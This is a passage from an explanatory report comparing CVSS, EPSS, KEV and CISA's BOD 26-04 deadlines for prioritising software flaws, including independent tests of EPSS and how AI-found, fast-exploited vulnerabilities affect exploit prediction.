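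The time limit starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency identifies it on a machine and records it, whichever comes first. The deadlines in the table become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, though CISA was already setting dates for new KEV entries. The directive replaces two older ones, including the one that created KEV.

In the forensic check, the agency looks for signs that attackers have already broken in. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA recommends that staff save evidence, such as the contents of a machine's memory, before they apply the patch, and finish a report within 72 hours. The check is worth the effort because, in the Ghost attacks, some sites were still compromised after their owners had updated. But it makes the most urgent flaws more work than an ordinary update, which leaves less capacity for the rest.

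Neither CVSS nor EPSS appears in the table. The control question covers part of what CVSS measures, and the KEV question relies on confirmed exploitation, not a forecast. CERT/CC had suggested using a high EPSS score as evidence of exploitation in SSVC, but CISA didn't do so. An agency can still use EPSS to choose between flaws with the same deadline.

Flaws left for the "next upgrade" have no fixed due date. This resembles the hospital study's advice to keep the lowest class permanently below the others. However, an attacker who has already entered the network through another machine can reach flaws that aren't publicly exposed. CISA partly allows for this by setting a 60-day deadline for unexposed flaws if attackers can automate the exploit.

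The table also depends on correct answers. VulnCheck's *CISA BOD 26-04* lists answering the four questions as a challenge for agencies, and *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, from Minimus, another security company, says the directive's success depends on the quality of the data about each flaw. If an agency's records wrongly showed the public Ghost blog as internal, the deadline would be 60 days instead of three.

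## How well have the scores picked out the flaws that attackers went on to use?

Researchers test a score by taking its rankings from a past date and counting how many of the flaws that attackers later used were near the top. The developers of EPSS have published several such tests, and EPSS does very well in them. Researchers outside the project have run fewer tests and got weaker results, partly because they asked a harder question.

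### The developers' tests

For version 4 of EPSS, Empirical Security took the scores of 1 February 2025 and used the sensors that supply data to EPSS to record which flaws attackers tried to use over the next 30 days. The company compared fixing everything that CVSS rates 7 or higher with fixing everything above an EPSS threshold, which was set so that both rules would catch about the same share of the attacked flaws.

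| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS, set to match that coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

About 239,000 flaws had a CVSS score, so the CVSS rule would have a team fix about 121,000 of them and the EPSS rule about 14,000. A team that picked half of all flaws at random would catch about half of the attacked ones, so the CVSS rule does only about 1.5 times as well as chance. The EPSS rule does about 12 times as well as chance. Because the CVSS rule's top class holds half of all flaws, it fills a team's whole capacity once the load reaches 2, when flaws arrive twice as fast as the team can fix them.

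A stricter CVSS threshold leaves fewer flaws to fix but misses more of the ones that attackers use. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* compared CVSS with version 3 of EPSS by using each to select about 28,000 flaws, or 15% of the total at the time. The CVSS selection included 33.5% of the flaws attacked in the following month, and the EPSS selection included 90.4%.

### Judging the whole list at once

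Effort, coverage and efficiency all depend on where a team stops on the list. To judge a ranking as a whole, the developers use the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots efficiency against coverage. This area is roughly the average of the efficiency at each flaw that attackers used, calculated over the list from the top down to that flaw.

Suppose a list has five flaws and attackers use the ones in first and fourth place. Efficiency is 1 out of 1 at the first and 2 out of 4 at the fourth, so the average is 0.75. If the two used flaws were in first and second place, the average would be 1. For a long list in random order, the average is about equal to the share of its flaws that attackers use.

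Empirical Security reports that, on data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, while a random order would have scored about 0.025. The announcement doesn't name the measure, but its description fits the share of listed flaws that turn out to be attacked, averaged over all levels of coverage. If so, that share would be about 63% for version 5, up from 51% for version 4.

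These numbers are only comparable within one test. Version 3 scored 0.78 on data from December 2022, which is higher than version 5's current score, but attackers were then using about 4% of all flaws and the sensors were different. CVSS scored 0.051 in the same test, barely better than a random order. Models also get worse with age. Empirical Security says that version 3 lost a little accuracy over its two years of use. Version 4 was more than a year old in May 2026, so some of version 5's lead may come from newer training data.

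### CVSS on other people's data

CVSS also did poorly in a study that didn't use the EPSS sensors. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared the 49,599 flaws then in the US vulnerability database with 1,277 that the antivirus company Symantec had found in viruses and network attacks. The study counted a CVSS score of 6 or more as a warning.

Of the 1,277 attacked flaws, 1,005 had a score of 6 or more, a coverage of 78.7%. But 56% of the whole database also scored that high, and attackers used only about 3.6% of those flaws, which is the efficiency. These figures are close to the ones for 2025, although they come from another company's data, an older version of CVSS and a lower threshold. A flaw rated 6 or more was still about three times as likely to be attacked as one rated lower.

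Counts like these can mislead, because Symantec may not notice attacks on old or rare software, and the database lists a lot of it. Allodi and Massacci therefore borrowed the case-control design from medicine. They took the flaws that attackers had used (the cases), drew random samples of flaws with similar characteristics (the controls), and tested how well a high score distinguished the two groups. The journal version, Allodi and Massacci's *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), compares this method to the 1950s research that linked smoking to lung cancer.

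By one estimate, fixing flaws based only on their CVSS scores would reduce risk by about 3%. Also considering published exploits and exploits for sale on the black market could raise that to as much as 60%. The best predictor of attack by far was whether a flaw appeared in the exploit kits that criminals sell to each other. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the flaws in those kits, 4% of the others with published exploit code, and 2% of the rest. So facts about what attackers were doing predicted attacks much better than facts about the flaw, which is also the idea behind EPSS.

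### An independent test of new flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo published the most careful independent test of EPSS so far, *Ties at the Top*, in November 2026. They used archived data to find each new flaw's EPSS and CVSS scores 30 days after it entered the US database, and removed flaws that CISA had already listed in KEV by then. They used each scoring system to select 5% of the remaining flaws, and counted a selection as correct if CISA added the flaw to KEV in the next 180 days. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

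| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each score selects | 1,919 | 758 |
| Added to KEV later | 40 | 11 |
| – selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| – selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| – selected by neither | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from a random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly did better in the 2025 group. Of the 40 flaws, 14 were only on the EPSS list and three were only on the CVSS list. If the two scores were equally good and the flaws were independent of each other, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 80 tries.

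The 2026 group has too few exploited flaws to show which score is better. Catching three of 11 is consistent with true coverage anywhere from 6% to 61%. The apparent fall from 40% to 27% may be due to chance alone, since EPSS caught 38% in both groups (23 of 60 flaws and 6 of 16) when Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test with scores from day 7.

Even in 2025, only one in every 120 flaws on the EPSS list reached KEV, and most of the flaws that reached KEV were on neither list. Using both lists together wouldn't have helped much. They share only 268 flaws, so a team would have had to fix 3,570 to catch 19 of the 40 that reached KEV. Fixing the top 3,837 by EPSS alone would have caught 20.

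### Ties at 9.8

A team that fixes the top 5% of flaws by CVSS can't choose them by score alone, because too many flaws tie at the cutoff. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8 and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8. After taking the 241, the team had room for only 1,678 of the 3,743. In the 2026 group, it had room for only 589 of the 1,434 flaws at 9.8.

The formula makes such a tie almost inevitable. Any flaw with the worst answer to every question except whether the damage crosses a security boundary gets 3.89 for exploitability and 5.87 for impact. The sum, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8. The score can go higher only if the damage does cross a security boundary.

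Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by taking the flaws published earliest, but they also worked out what other choices could have achieved. Three of the flaws that reached KEV were above 9.8 and six were at 9.8. With the worst luck the team would have caught three, with the best luck nine, and by drawing lots it would have caught an average of

3 + 6 × 1,678/3,743 = 5.7

Even the best choice among the tied flaws would therefore have caught far fewer than the 16 that EPSS caught. In the 2026 group, EPSS caught three, while CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five depending on how ties were broken, so either could have come out ahead. The researchers took the earliest of the tied flaws, which filled their remaining places with ones published by 11 February, so they missed the tied flaw published on 11 March.

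Tied CVSS scores are a problem at other budgets too. Empirical Security's *Performance* reports that in the first five months of 2026, fixing every flaw scored 9.9 or above meant fixing 2.3% of all flaws and covered 9.5% of the attacked ones. Including the 9.8s raised those shares to 10% and 30%, and CVSS has no cutoff in between. EPSS scores are finer, and at most 19 flaws were tied at any of the stopping points that Martinuz and Ceravolo tested.

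### Who supplied the score

Calling a ranking "by CVSS" also leaves out who assigned the scores. In the 2025 group, analysts at the US database had scored only 19.6% of the flaws by day 30. Other organisations, often the ones that issued the CVE, had scored 62.8%, and 17.6% had no usable score. Six of the 40 flaws later added to KEV had no usable score, so no CVSS ranking could have caught them, while EPSS had a score for every flaw.

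When Martinuz and Ceravolo left out the scores from other organisations, CVSS caught only one of the 40 in 2025 and none of the 11 in 2026. US analysts had scored just six of the 40 and two of the 11 by then, so this doesn't show that they score badly. Two teams could both say they ranked flaws by CVSS, but the one whose tools read only the official US scores would have had a far worse ranking than the one whose tools read them all.

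A flaw's rank can also change a lot when a different organisation scores it. A week after CVE-2025-68613 came out in December 2025, another organisation had scored it 9.9 and it was on both lists. By day 30 the US database had scored it 8.8. The researchers preferred the official score, so the flaw fell behind at least 3,984 others and off the CVSS list. Meanwhile its EPSS score had risen from 0.035 to 0.638, and CISA added it to KEV on 11 March 2026. NIST stopped routinely adding its own scores in April, so CVSS rankings now rely even more on the issuers' scores.

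### Why coverage falls from 75% to 40%

EPSS picked out about 75% of attacked flaws in its developers' test of version 4 and 40% of the 2025 flaws that were later added to KEV. It flagged 6% of all flaws in the first test and 5% in the second, a difference too small to explain much of the gap. The tests differ mainly in which flaws they include and what they count as an attack.

The developers rank every published flaw, including many that attackers have been using for years. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old. Attackers also tend to stay with the same flaws. Sensors detected attacks on 12,243 flaws in the version 3 data over six and a half years, and almost 8,000 of these were attacked in December 2022 alone.

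For that version, the developers trained the model on a year of attacks up to October 2022 and tested it on attacks from that December. The two periods were separate, but the same flaws were in both. A flaw that attackers used every month helped to train the model and then counted as a success in the test. Predicting that attacks will continue is useful, but much easier than predicting the first attack on a new flaw.

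A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of the flaws attacked in a month were already under attack before, and a rule catches 85% of those but only 40% of the newly attacked ones. Its total coverage is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76

which is about what the developers report, although the rule misses most new attacks.

Martinuz and Ceravolo test only new flaws and leave out those already known to be under attack. Of the 132 flaws in the 2025 group that CISA added to KEV by the end of the study, 92 were listed within the first 30 days and so were excluded. The remaining 40 were listed later, and at day 30 there were fewer signs that attackers would use them. A team that started ranking on day 30 would have been too late for the other 92, whichever score it used.

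The definition of an attack differs just as much. The developers count any attempt that a sensor detects, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw, while CISA's KEV list includes far fewer flaws. In December 2022, sensors detected activity against just 53.2% of the flaws in KEV, and those made up only 5.9% of all the flaws under attack. A model trained on sensor data therefore learns to predict detected attempts rather than KEV listings, which puts it at a disadvantage when it is tested against KEV. The test also checks 30-day forecasts against a 180-day window.

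But KEV is an imperfect measure too. Attackers may well have used many of the 1,903 selected flaws that never reached it, which would make the measured efficiency too low. CISA's listing dates can also lag behind the attacks. Both tests count each exploited flaw once, whether it hit one company or thousands. Cyentia reports that half of all exploited flaws never turn up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organisation in ten. A rule could therefore miss most exploited flaws and still stop most attacks, or the reverse, and neither test would show it.

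EPSS did about 12 times as well as random selection in the developers' test and 8 times as well on the new flaws of 2025, a smaller drop than the coverage figures suggest. The developers' figure is the better guide for a team that has just taken over a neglected network full of old flaws. A team that keeps up with old flaws and wants to know which of this month's to fix first can expect EPSS to miss more than half of the new flaws that CISA later lists.

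### Did EPSS give any warning?

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) were more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, concluding that it underperforms as a predictor. For 1,226 flaws in KEV, they looked up the highest EPSS score each had reached before CISA listed it, using one score a month. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5 before the listing, and 22.4% had no score by then.

The 19.9% figure is correct but doesn't measure what a team needs to know. Attacks on any one flaw are rare, so a well-calibrated model will seldom put the chance at 50% or more, and teams that use EPSS act at much lower scores. In the version 3 test, a threshold of 0.088 caught 82% of attacked flaws. CVE-2025-68613 scored 0.035, which put it in the top 5% of new flaws. Monthly scores also miss any rise in the last weeks before a listing, and a flaw published and added to KEV in the same month would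 appear to have no score. The scores date from May 2021 to December 2024, so some come from versions of EPSS much weaker than the current one.

Koscinski and colleagues also compared scores for 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, 13 of which were in KEV. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or more, but it also gave more than half of all 600 such a score. EPSS scored nine of the 13 below 0.1 and one above 0.7, and had no score for the other three. The researchers took every EPSS score on 9 July 2024, the day Microsoft published the last batch, so the newest flaws had had no time to get one.

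### How much the scores disagree

The same study compared how four systems ranked the 600 flaws: CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a score from a neural network that reads the flaw's description. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Ties made the lists hard to compare. For example, the "top 20" by CVSS contained 198 flaws.

The researchers also sorted the scores into bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was close to 0 for every pair of scoring systems. This is partly because most CVSS scores are in the upper bands and nearly all EPSS scores are in the lowest one, so the two would hardly ever land in the same band even if they put the flaws in exactly the same order. The rank correlations are a fairer test, and they too were mostly weak.

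CVSS and EPSS measure different things, so their results should differ, and only a comparison with later attacks can show which is more useful for deciding what to fix first. But the choice of score largely determines which flaws a team will fix. In the 2025 group, only 14% of the flaws on the CVSS list were also on the EPSS list.

People also disagree when they use the same system. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 196 professional CVSS users, whose ratings of a flaw differed from person to person and even when the same person rated it again later. The paper's own study compared four systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers struck in 2015, and their scores also differed a good deal. EPSS gave very low scores to flaws in substation equipment, probably because criminals who want money rarely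 attack it. Power grid operators also face attackers with other motives, so a low EPSS score gives them little reassurance.

### Scores tested on what they were built from

IronMiner, one of the four systems in the power-grid study, is a commercial score from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hellsten and colleagues report that it correctly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in KEV. But Lockheed Martin trained IronMiner to predict whether a flaw is in KEV, so it should recognise most of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well it would identify flaws that CISA hasn't listed yet.

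SSVC has a similar advantage in the Microsoft study. Koscinski and colleagues counted a flaw as under active attack if it was in KEV, then checked how SSVC rated the flaws in KEV. SSVC put all 13 in its top category when the importance of the affected system was set to the highest level. This result largely follows from the method, since a KEV listing had already raised their ratings.

EPSS is open to a milder version of the same objection. The developers train it on attacks that certain sensors detect and then test it on later attacks detected by the same sensors. Where the sensors miss attacks on a product, the test counts the model's low scores for that product's flaws as correct. The comparison with CVSS also somewhat favors EPSS, which has the CVSS answers among its inputs and learns from the sensors' records, so it ought to beat CVSS on those records. Outsiders can't rerun the tests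 to see how much this matters because the data are private, as CERT/CC complained.

Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided most of this. EPSS also uses KEV listings as an input, but they removed every flaw that was already in KEV when they took the scores, and they took the outcomes from CISA rather than the sensors. Some of the same security companies may report attacks to CISA, so the two sources aren't fully separate. Still, the result of 16 against 5 is the best evidence that EPSS ranks new flaws better than CVSS does, and it is stronger evidence than the developers' much larger numbers.

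A study can also go wrong by taking its scores too late. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) proposed a rule that combines all three sources. It selects a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. They tested the rule on 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security companies reported that attackers had used 90 of them.

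| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 16,182 | 81 of 90 |
| EPSS 0.088 or higher | about 900 | 44 of 90 |
| In KEV | about 105 | 78 of 90 |
| Combined rule | about 850 | 77 of 90 |

In Shimizu and Hashimoto's figures, KEV alone catches one more exploited flaw than the combined rule, with about an eighth of the work. Adding EPSS to KEV brought in seven more exploited flaws, but the CVSS condition then removed eight. Shimizu and Hashimoto stress that the combined rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS, with nearly the same coverage. They also write that the combination finds 48 flaws that neither KEV nor EPSS would find individually, but KEV alone finds 41 of these and EPSS alone finds the other seven.

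The good result for KEV isn't a forecast, because Shimizu and Hashimoto took the KEV list from 30 April 2023, the last day of the study, when attackers had already used many of the flaws. CISA's evidence probably also overlapped with the companies' reports. Even with EPSS scores from that same day, EPSS caught only 49%, not far from the 40% in the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo. A team that had to decide in the week a flaw came out would often have had no KEV listing to go by.

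## Do exploit predictions hold for flaws found by AI and exploited within days?

EPSS is trained on past attacks, so it predicts well only while attackers keep choosing flaws much as they did before. The best independent test covered flaws published up to March 2026, just before Project Glasswing started. Since then, attackers may have begun exploiting a larger share of new flaws, exploiting them sooner, or relying more on flaws that have no score yet.

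### How many AI-found flaws attackers use

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI tools, or 1.3%, by mid-2026. Garrity merged his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then checked the merged list against VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws, which is separate from CISA's and lists more flaws. Of the 126 Anthropic findings with a published CVE, only the Ghost flaw was among the 14.

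Garrity compares the 1.3% with a figure of 1.4% for all flaws and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to attract attackers, but the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026 as a share of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in those months. Three in ten of the 495 were more than a year old, whereas the AI-found flaws are presumably almost all recent.

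A fairer comparison is with other recent flaws. About 200 of the half-year's new CVEs (0.6%) showed signs of exploitation within 31 days. Adding every flaw that attackers first exploited within a year of publication gives an upper limit of 1.0%. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers may exploit them no more often than other new flaws, or more than twice as often.

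The count is also early, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces months after a flaw is published. Anthropic's big search began in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI began similar ones in May (The Next Web, *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*, 2026).

FIRST's forecasters were also calm at mid-year. APNIC reports that they said the number of CVEs that matter, meaning those in KEV or with an EPSS score above 10%, had stayed largely flat despite the flood of new CVEs. The EPSS threshold doesn't help in judging EPSS itself, because the number of high scores would also stay flat if the model failed to recognise a new kind of attack.

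### Google's count

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found a sharp rise in exploited flaws between January 2025 and August 2026. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, rose from eight a month to 11. The rest of the increase, a little over half, came from n-days, which already had a public patch.

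Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that exploited flaws Google rates High Risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Total exploited flaws over the same periods were 127 and 141, which leaves 99 and 66 with lower ratings. Those lower-rated flaws averaged 8.25 a month in both periods, so the whole rise in the monthly rate came from High Risk flaws.

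A Google analyst told Greig that a High Risk flaw is one that attackers can exploit reliably and usually on a wide scale, with a direct effect and no major obstacle. Much of this information is in a flaw's description on the first day, so EPSS can use it. The rise may therefore be less of a problem for EPSS than it looks, unless Google raises a flaw's rating after seeing attacks.

AI-found flaws differ from others. Half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% medium and 69% low for the others. Only about 3% of each group was rated higher than medium. Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their tools, which is mostly at critical infrastructure.

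A model can handle a change like this in the mix of flaws. EPSS already uses the type of mistake and the damage it allows, so a flaw that permits remote code execution gets a higher score whoever found it. Predictions would become less accurate if attackers began to treat flaws with the same description differently than before.

### Why the counts disagree

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
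|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age first seen exploited, per half-year | about 450 (second half) | 495 |
| VulnCheck | New flaws exploited within 31 days, per half-year | 194 | about 200 |
| Google | Exploited flaws, per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Google | High Risk flaws disclosed, per month | – | 131 in January, 350 in August |

The last row, from Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, is hard to reconcile with the subset that the forecasters described as flat. High Risk flaws more than doubled while remaining about 3% of all disclosures. But the forecasters wrote at mid-year and used different definitions, so both may be right.

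Timing also explains some of the gap between VulnCheck's and Google's figures. Google's include August, when zero-days jumped to 22. Without August, the average was nine or ten a month, little more than in 2025.

The companies also watch different places. Of VulnCheck's 79 sources, Patchstack, a firm that protects WordPress websites, was most often the first to report an exploited flaw. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in website software, while Google's report stresses appliances at the edge of company networks. Counts also disagreed before the AI surge. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the number of exploited new flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, while VulnCheck saw no change in early exploitation that year.

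The share of flaws exploited depends even more on the definition of exploitation. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, while a diary entry published by SANS (2026), a security training organisation, puts the usual share of all CVEs at 5 to 7%. We can't tell from the totals alone whether exploitation rose by a tenth or by two thirds.

The sources agree more closely on the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. The 127 exploited flaws Google counted in 2025 were about 0.26% of that year's CVEs, slightly more than the share in 2026. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. A lower share makes every rule less efficient, but it doesn't by itself make the ranking less accurate.

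### How researchers measure speed

Researchers measure time to exploit between different dates. They may start counting when the patch is released or when the CVE is published, and stop at the first sign of an attack, the publication of exploit code or a KEV listing.

Exploits can seem to come early or late depending on whether they are timed from the patch or from the CVE. Some years ago, Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied 11,079 published exploits. On average, an exploit came out 37 days after the patch but 23 days before the CVE, because the CVE often appeared long after the patch.

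A few very early attacks can also make the mean time from publication to exploitation negative. Suppose attackers use four flaws 10, 20, 30 and 40 days after publication, and a fifth 200 days before it. The mean is −20 days, but the median is 20 days and four of the five owners had at least ten days to act. In a comment on Schneier's blog post *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a reader cites a mean of −7 days from M-Trends, a yearly report by Google's security firm Mandiant. Even if the reader quotes it correctly, this figure doesn't mean that attackers usually get in a week before publication.

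Medians are steadier, and VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But over the same period, the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. The median may have fallen partly because many more flaws are new, which tends to make the exploited ones younger even if attackers work no faster.

Studies that use the KEV listing date as the date of exploitation partly measure how fast CISA works. CISA's staff add entries by hand, usually on US working days, so a flaw that attackers start using at a weekend can take two or three days to be listed, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The lag is often much longer. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found evidence of exploitation before CISA's listing in most cases, sometimes years before.

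### A 30-day forecast against a four-day attack

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, groups the 495 flaws by the time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation.

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or the same day | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 39% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 70% |
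| 1–2 years after | 56 | 81% |
| More than 2 years after | 92 | 100% |

EPSS can't forecast the 116 cases in the top row, because it scores only published CVEs. It has time to update for the 61% that attackers first used more than a month after publication, since the score has had at least 30 daily updates by then. The 75 cases in between are difficult because the model has only a few days of data to use.

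Hacktron AI, a research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let anyone run commands on the machine without an account. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. A team that checked its exploit prediction scores once a week might have had only one chance to react in that time.

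An EPSS score gives the chance that a flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days, but not when in that period an attack is likely. For a flaw with a score of 30%, the chance of an attack in the first four days is about 4% if attacks are equally likely on every day, but 15% if half of all attacks on such flaws come within four days. The second case calls for a much faster fix, though the score is the same.

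A flaw's early EPSS score also depends on what people have published about it. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* looked at 63,862 CVEs from January 2024 to September 2025 and found public proof-of-concept code (a demonstration exploit) for 2.6% of them. For 56% of those, the code appeared in less than seven days. EPSS uses published exploit code as an input, so a score can climb steeply in the first week or two, as CVE-2025-68613's did in the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, but not before the code is out.

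### When a patch or a rumour is enough

With AI, published exploit code may no longer predict attacks. Comparing the code before and after a patch often reveals the flaw, but this used to take a specialist hours or days. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to turn patches and advisories into exploits, which would explain the growth in n-days. They offer no direct proof.

If they are right, a vendor that finds and patches a flaw first protects only the deployers who update at once. Attackers can use the patch to work out how to attack the rest, so The Next Web's argument that attackers never reach such flaws doesn't hold for everyone. Empirical Security counted 1,408 Microsoft CVEs in a single monthly release, more than in all of 2025. Attackers could use AI tools to search those fixes for the few flaws worth exploiting, without anyone publishing code that EPSS could detect.

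Attackers may not even need a patch to find a flaw. Schneier quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps to maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but his AI agents found it well before the public patch. Maintainers normally keep a flaw secret, or under embargo, while they prepare the fix. The programmer Simon Willison commented that embargoes look incompatible with discovery this fast. An attacker with the same information could exploit the flaw before it had a CVE, a patch or a score. One maintainer's experience doesn't show how often attackers do this.

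One experiment appears to support the broader worry that ease of exploitation no longer separates dangerous flaws from harmless ones. In *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), AI agents built small programs containing 603 known flaws and then attacked them. The agents succeeded on 409 (68%), at about $1.50 per flaw, and their success rate was about the same whatever the flaw's EPSS or CVSS score.

The flat rate comes mostly from the building step. Agents got 424 of the programs running and then triggered the flaw in 96.5% of them. Whether a program can be built has little to do with how hard its flaw is to exploit in a real company. The programs were also built to be easy targets, for example by showing their error messages to the attacker. The lowest level of success only required triggering the flaw.

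EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, not how easy it is to exploit. That likelihood also depends on who runs the software and what an attacker could gain. If AI makes exploits easy to write for every flaw, those factors should matter more and published exploit code should matter less. A model trained when working exploits were scarce would then give exploit code too much weight until its developers retrained it.

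### Low and missing scores when a flaw enters KEV

According to Shaikh's summary, studies by Parla and by Gordeychik found that EPSS scores are often low or missing when a flaw enters KEV. Koscinski and colleagues found the same, and 22.4% of the KEV flaws they studied had no score before listing. That is close to the 23 to 29% of flaws that VulnCheck saw exploited by the day of publication, so many of the missing scores probably belong to flaws that attackers were exploiting before a CVE was public. No forecasting method based on CVE records could have scored those flaws in advance. Deployers can still act on them once CISA lists them, though that may be well after the first attack.

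Low scores on the day of listing are a bigger problem for EPSS. A score of 3% can still rank a flaw near the top, but exploitation should be easy to predict by then. Somebody usually had evidence of it earlier, so the score should already have risen if the EPSS sensors had seen the attacks. A low score suggests that the attacks were too few or too narrowly targeted for the sensors to detect. For example, spies who break into a handful of ministries leave little trace in data from ordinary company networks.

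CISA's KEV list also omits some flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines, called canaries, to observe attacks. In the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws on those machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. Attackers used two of the unlisted flaws, both in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, to steal login credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Testing EPSS against KEV alone leaves out attacks like these.

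### Flaws without a CVE record

Some flaws never get a score because the public CVE list has no record of them. An organisation can reserve a CVE identifier before it publishes the details. Sometimes it then ships the fix and names the identifier in an advisory but never completes the record. The CVE Program calls these identifiers "Reserved but Public". Empirical Security found at least 1,983 of them on 5 October 2026, some with a public exploit.

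Many more flaws have no CVE identifier. VulnDB, a commercial database, covers over 116,000 of them, according to jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026). EPSS scores about 318,000 CVEs, so it misses roughly a quarter of catalogued flaws. The same post argues that the CVE list also overcounts flaws, since at least 4,000 of the CVEs assigned in 2025 don't represent distinct ones.

A missing CVE record matters less for cloud services, where customers have no patch to install or rank. Google notes that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. A missing record matters more for small programs that people generate with AI and use for a few days. FIRST's forecasters expect many flaws in this "ephemeral software" never to enter any registry.

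Attackers exploit some flaws that have no CVE record. VulnCheck issued the CVEs for 34 of the 495 flaws, about 7%. If it hadn't, EPSS would probably have scored some of them later or not at all.

### What retraining can fix

Defenders of EPSS reply that it updates its scores daily, so a score can rise the day after somebody publishes an exploit or sensors detect attacks. Hellsten and colleagues note that the developers also retrain the model regularly on new patterns of exploitation. It can therefore learn that exploit code has become a weaker sign of coming attacks, or that attackers have turned to a new kind of product.

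Recent evidence gives this reply some support. Empirical Security reports that exploited flaws have not kept pace with disclosures in 2026 and are easier to spot than the number of disclosures suggests, which fits Google's finding that the growth is all in High Risk flaws. However, the company runs EPSS and sells related products. Its head of research, Gamblin, also works on FIRST's forecasts, so the company's reassuring report and FIRST's reassuring forecasts aren't independent.

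Users outside the company still rely on the scores. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) counts about 3,700 CVEs with a CVSS score of 9 or more and finds that 95% of them have an EPSS score below 5%. Keeping only those with an EPSS score of 50% or more cuts the list to 32, but 25 of those were already in CISA's KEV catalogue, so EPSS added only seven. Talos also notes that 46% of the KEV flaws it was tracking halfway through 2026 date from 2025 or earlier, and a model trained on past attacks should do well on these.

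Retraining lags behind changes in how flaws are found and exploited. The developers need data from attacks before they can retrain the model, and new versions have come more than a year apart. Version 5 came out in June 2026, before disclosures passed 10,000 a month and before August's jump in zero-days. Even with newer data, the model couldn't score a flaw that has no CVE record or give warning of one that attackers exploited before it was published.

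Within those limits, researchers could test this directly by repeating the independent test on flaws published since April and scoring the AI-found ones separately. They would need more cases than Garrity had in June, because if EPSS caught six of his 14 exploited flaws, its true coverage could be from 18% to 71%.

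## Does ranking by exploit probability beat patching everything quickly?

A deployer with more open flaws than time can follow one of four policies:

- fix flaws in the order they arrive
- fix the most severe flaws first, usually by CVSS score
- fix the flaws in KEV, then work down the rest by EPSS score
- let software install every update as soon as it comes out

### The case for each policy

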